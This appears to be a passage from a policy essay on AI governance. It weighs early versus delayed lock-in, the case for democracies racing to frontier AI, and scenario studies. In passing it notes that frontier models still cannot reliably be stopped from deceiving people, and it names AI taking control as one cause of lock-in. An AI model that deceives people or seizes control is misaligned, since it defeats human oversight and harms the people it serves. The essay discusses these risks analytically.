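If each of these two events had a 10 per cent chance and they could not both happen, the four futures would share the remaining 80 per cent. One dominant actor would have about 19 per cent, a joint order 5, undirected competition 34 and a plural order 22. The proportions between them stay the same as before only because the example assumes that each event is equally likely in all four futures. A race between careless companies would probably lose more of its share than a stable agreement would.

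### Whether early lock-in is worse

Many people who worry about lock-in think earlier lock-in would be worse, because people would have learned less. Their argument assumes that people will know more later, that whoever decides will use that knowledge, and that the decision will still be open.

The first of these is plausible because people need time to think, and rapid AI progress may leave them little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timescale, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

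AI advisers could help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. They compare the problem to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

People might also become worse at learning. Forethought's essay describes a future in which people can edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, and others might do something similar because their friends expect it. MacAskill also worries about losing the fresh views of new generations if parents and AI developers can choose the next generation's values. After changes like these, people might learn little from another century of discussion, so there would be less reason to wait.

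The second premise is weaker. A government that waits ten years but consults only its own supporters has gained little from the delay.

The third is where the two sides disagree most. Suppose a democratic country can settle the rules for advanced AI now, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing well, or wait and raise that chance to 80 per cent. While it waits, there is a probability q that an authoritarian rival settles the rules first, in which case the chance of a good result is only 20 per cent. Waiting is better when

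0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q > 0.6

which means that q has to be below one in three. So people who agree completely about the value of learning can still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about the rival.

That calculation assumes that a country which tries to move first will succeed. If it succeeds only half the time and its rival sets the rules the other half, trying to move first gives a good result 40 per cent of the time. Waiting is then better unless q is above two in three. q also isn't fixed, because a country that tries to move first gives its rival a reason to try too.

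Some commitments are better made early, even if most decisions should wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after AGI may be feasible only before an intelligence explosion. One reason is that a company or country that might lose has a reason to protect the losers, but loses that reason once it has won. An early promise to share power or hold elections can keep later choices open.

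### The case for moving first

The opposing argument is that democracies should build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to set the terms for everyone else. Its supporters reason that if someone is going to set those terms soon, it should be a country with elections and courts. Amodei made a version of this argument to Congress in 2023, three years before he called for pacing frontier AI development. He warned that a US pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

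*Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises the policy that often goes with this argument, which Abiri sums up as "win first, tidy up later". Under this policy, a country drops most of its safety rules, reaches the frontier before its rivals, and locks in its lead before treaties or norms can erode it. He thinks this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would have slowed the country down a lot, and the security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of AI that nobody checked.

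His best evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. American AI companies also attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese ones.

Part of this convergence may come from the tests. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points within a year, but the best models were close to full marks by then, so no large gap was possible. Defenders of moving first can also reply that people still did most AI research in those years. If AI research starts to accelerate itself, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it did in 2025. Abiri accepts that even a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. His evidence is therefore a reason not to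 sprint in today's conditions, but it can't establish what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

A democracy might not get to set the terms, however. Abiri argues that authoritarian states needn't build AGI themselves, because they can steal or copy somebody else's and remove its safeguards. This is a serious problem for a country that has also dropped its security rules. But one of his examples is unreliable, because he writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days and cites a news report from March 2023, a year before Meta released that model for anyone to download. Better security might delay a rival's access to a model for long enough to matter.

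Even if nothing leaked, particular people would control the AI, perhaps a president's advisers or a company's board, and a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy. Elections and courts give people some chance of preventing this, far more than they would have under a dictatorship. That is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner, provided the race doesn't weaken the elections and courts.

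Supporters of the sprint also say that researchers must experiment on the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, so delay would teach them little. Abiri replies that today's researchers have full access to frontier models and still can't reliably stop them from deceiving people. He points to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused some gene-splicing experiments agreed on containment levels matched to each experiment's risk. Research then continued for decades without a documented public health incident. The precedent is encouraging, but there was hardly a biotechnology industry then, and no company stood to lose customers by waiting.

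Abiri attributes to Bostrom the related argument that a leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries help everyone, so a country that goes slowly would fall behind but still benefit from others' safety research. Abiri answers that treaties can give an advantage to countries that comply, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which stigmatised attack but allowed research on defence. That comparison is rather weak, since armies can do without chemical weapons much more easily than an economy can do without AI.

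Competing countries can each justify relaxing their AI rules as a way to get ahead. Abiri sees a similar dynamic in China, which removed a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI before publishing the final version in July 2023, though it kept its content rules and security assessments. If two rival countries both relax their rules, neither gains much of an advantage, and both end up with less tested AI.

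The case for moving first is stronger than the argument for light regulation that people often base on it. A country can try to stay ahead by training researchers, building power stations and protecting its models from theft, while still requiring companies to test what they build. It has to choose between safety rules and a lead only when the rules cause long delays, as a six-month halt clearly would and incident reporting would not.

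### What scenario exercises can show

The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios mainly around whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control development. The scenarios are called "Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms race" and "Take-off". Each has two endings and a list of its assumptions.

The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, and says it prioritised their usefulness for policymaking. Its numerical projections cover only the computing power used for training and the automation of AI research, and it offers them as directional insights. The number of bad endings is therefore not evidence that things will probably go badly. New rules appear as events in the stories rather than as one of the two main variables, so readers can't compare the same world with and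 without them.

The British government's science office, GO-Science, used a slightly different method in *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six critical uncertainties into five narratives. Even with only two possible outcomes for each uncertainty, there would be 64 combinations, so choosing which ones to write up takes a lot of judgement.

One scenario study deals with light regulation directly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team compare four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

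- Countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI development, and later agree to halt it.
- The United States races ahead with a national project.
- Governments keep regulation light, much as they do today.
- Countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

Barnett and Scher favour the halt and think that all the other scenarios carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They also doubt that light regulation would be stable, because they expect governments to want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If so, laissez-faire is more likely to lead to state control than to last. Their conclusions rest on argument rather than a model, and depend heavily on their belief that superhuman AI would be very hard to control. A reader who doesn't share that belief has much less reason to prefer the halt.

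Scenarios also go out of date quickly. In "Plateau", AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026 because developers have run short of data and investment, but the best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising steadily in September. This makes "Plateau" a less useful guide to the next few years, at least with its original dates. The miss doesn't discredit the Centre's work, because the Centre never claimed that the scenario would come true.

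People also often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, has an 11 per cent chance of happening as written. Scenarios are better for testing plans than for predicting events. An official who reads "Silicon blackmail" can ask which public services would stop if three suppliers left, and act on the answer even if the scenario is very unlikely.

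### How much this century might settle

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill estimates that lock-in of all kinds will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control, such as concentrated power, institutions that AGI enforces, and the settlement of space. These causes would therefore remove more than a sixth of today's variance.

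Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, so that the variance is 2,500. Events this century would cut the variance by a third, to about 1,670, if they moved the chance of the good future from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent. The century would then matter a great deal, but both outcomes would still be possible.

The same estimate also fits a one in three chance that this century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing, since that too reduces the variance by a third on average. Almost everything would then depend on whether one decisive event happens and who is in charge when it does, whereas in the previous picture many decisions could each shift the odds a little.

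MacAskill supports his view with arguments about what AGI would make possible and forecasts of when it will arrive. In August 2025 he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. These forecasts cover only the technology, and he used his own judgement to get from them to a third of the variance. Someone who expects institutions to keep decaying as they always have could put that share at 5 per cent, and no experiment available today would show who is right.
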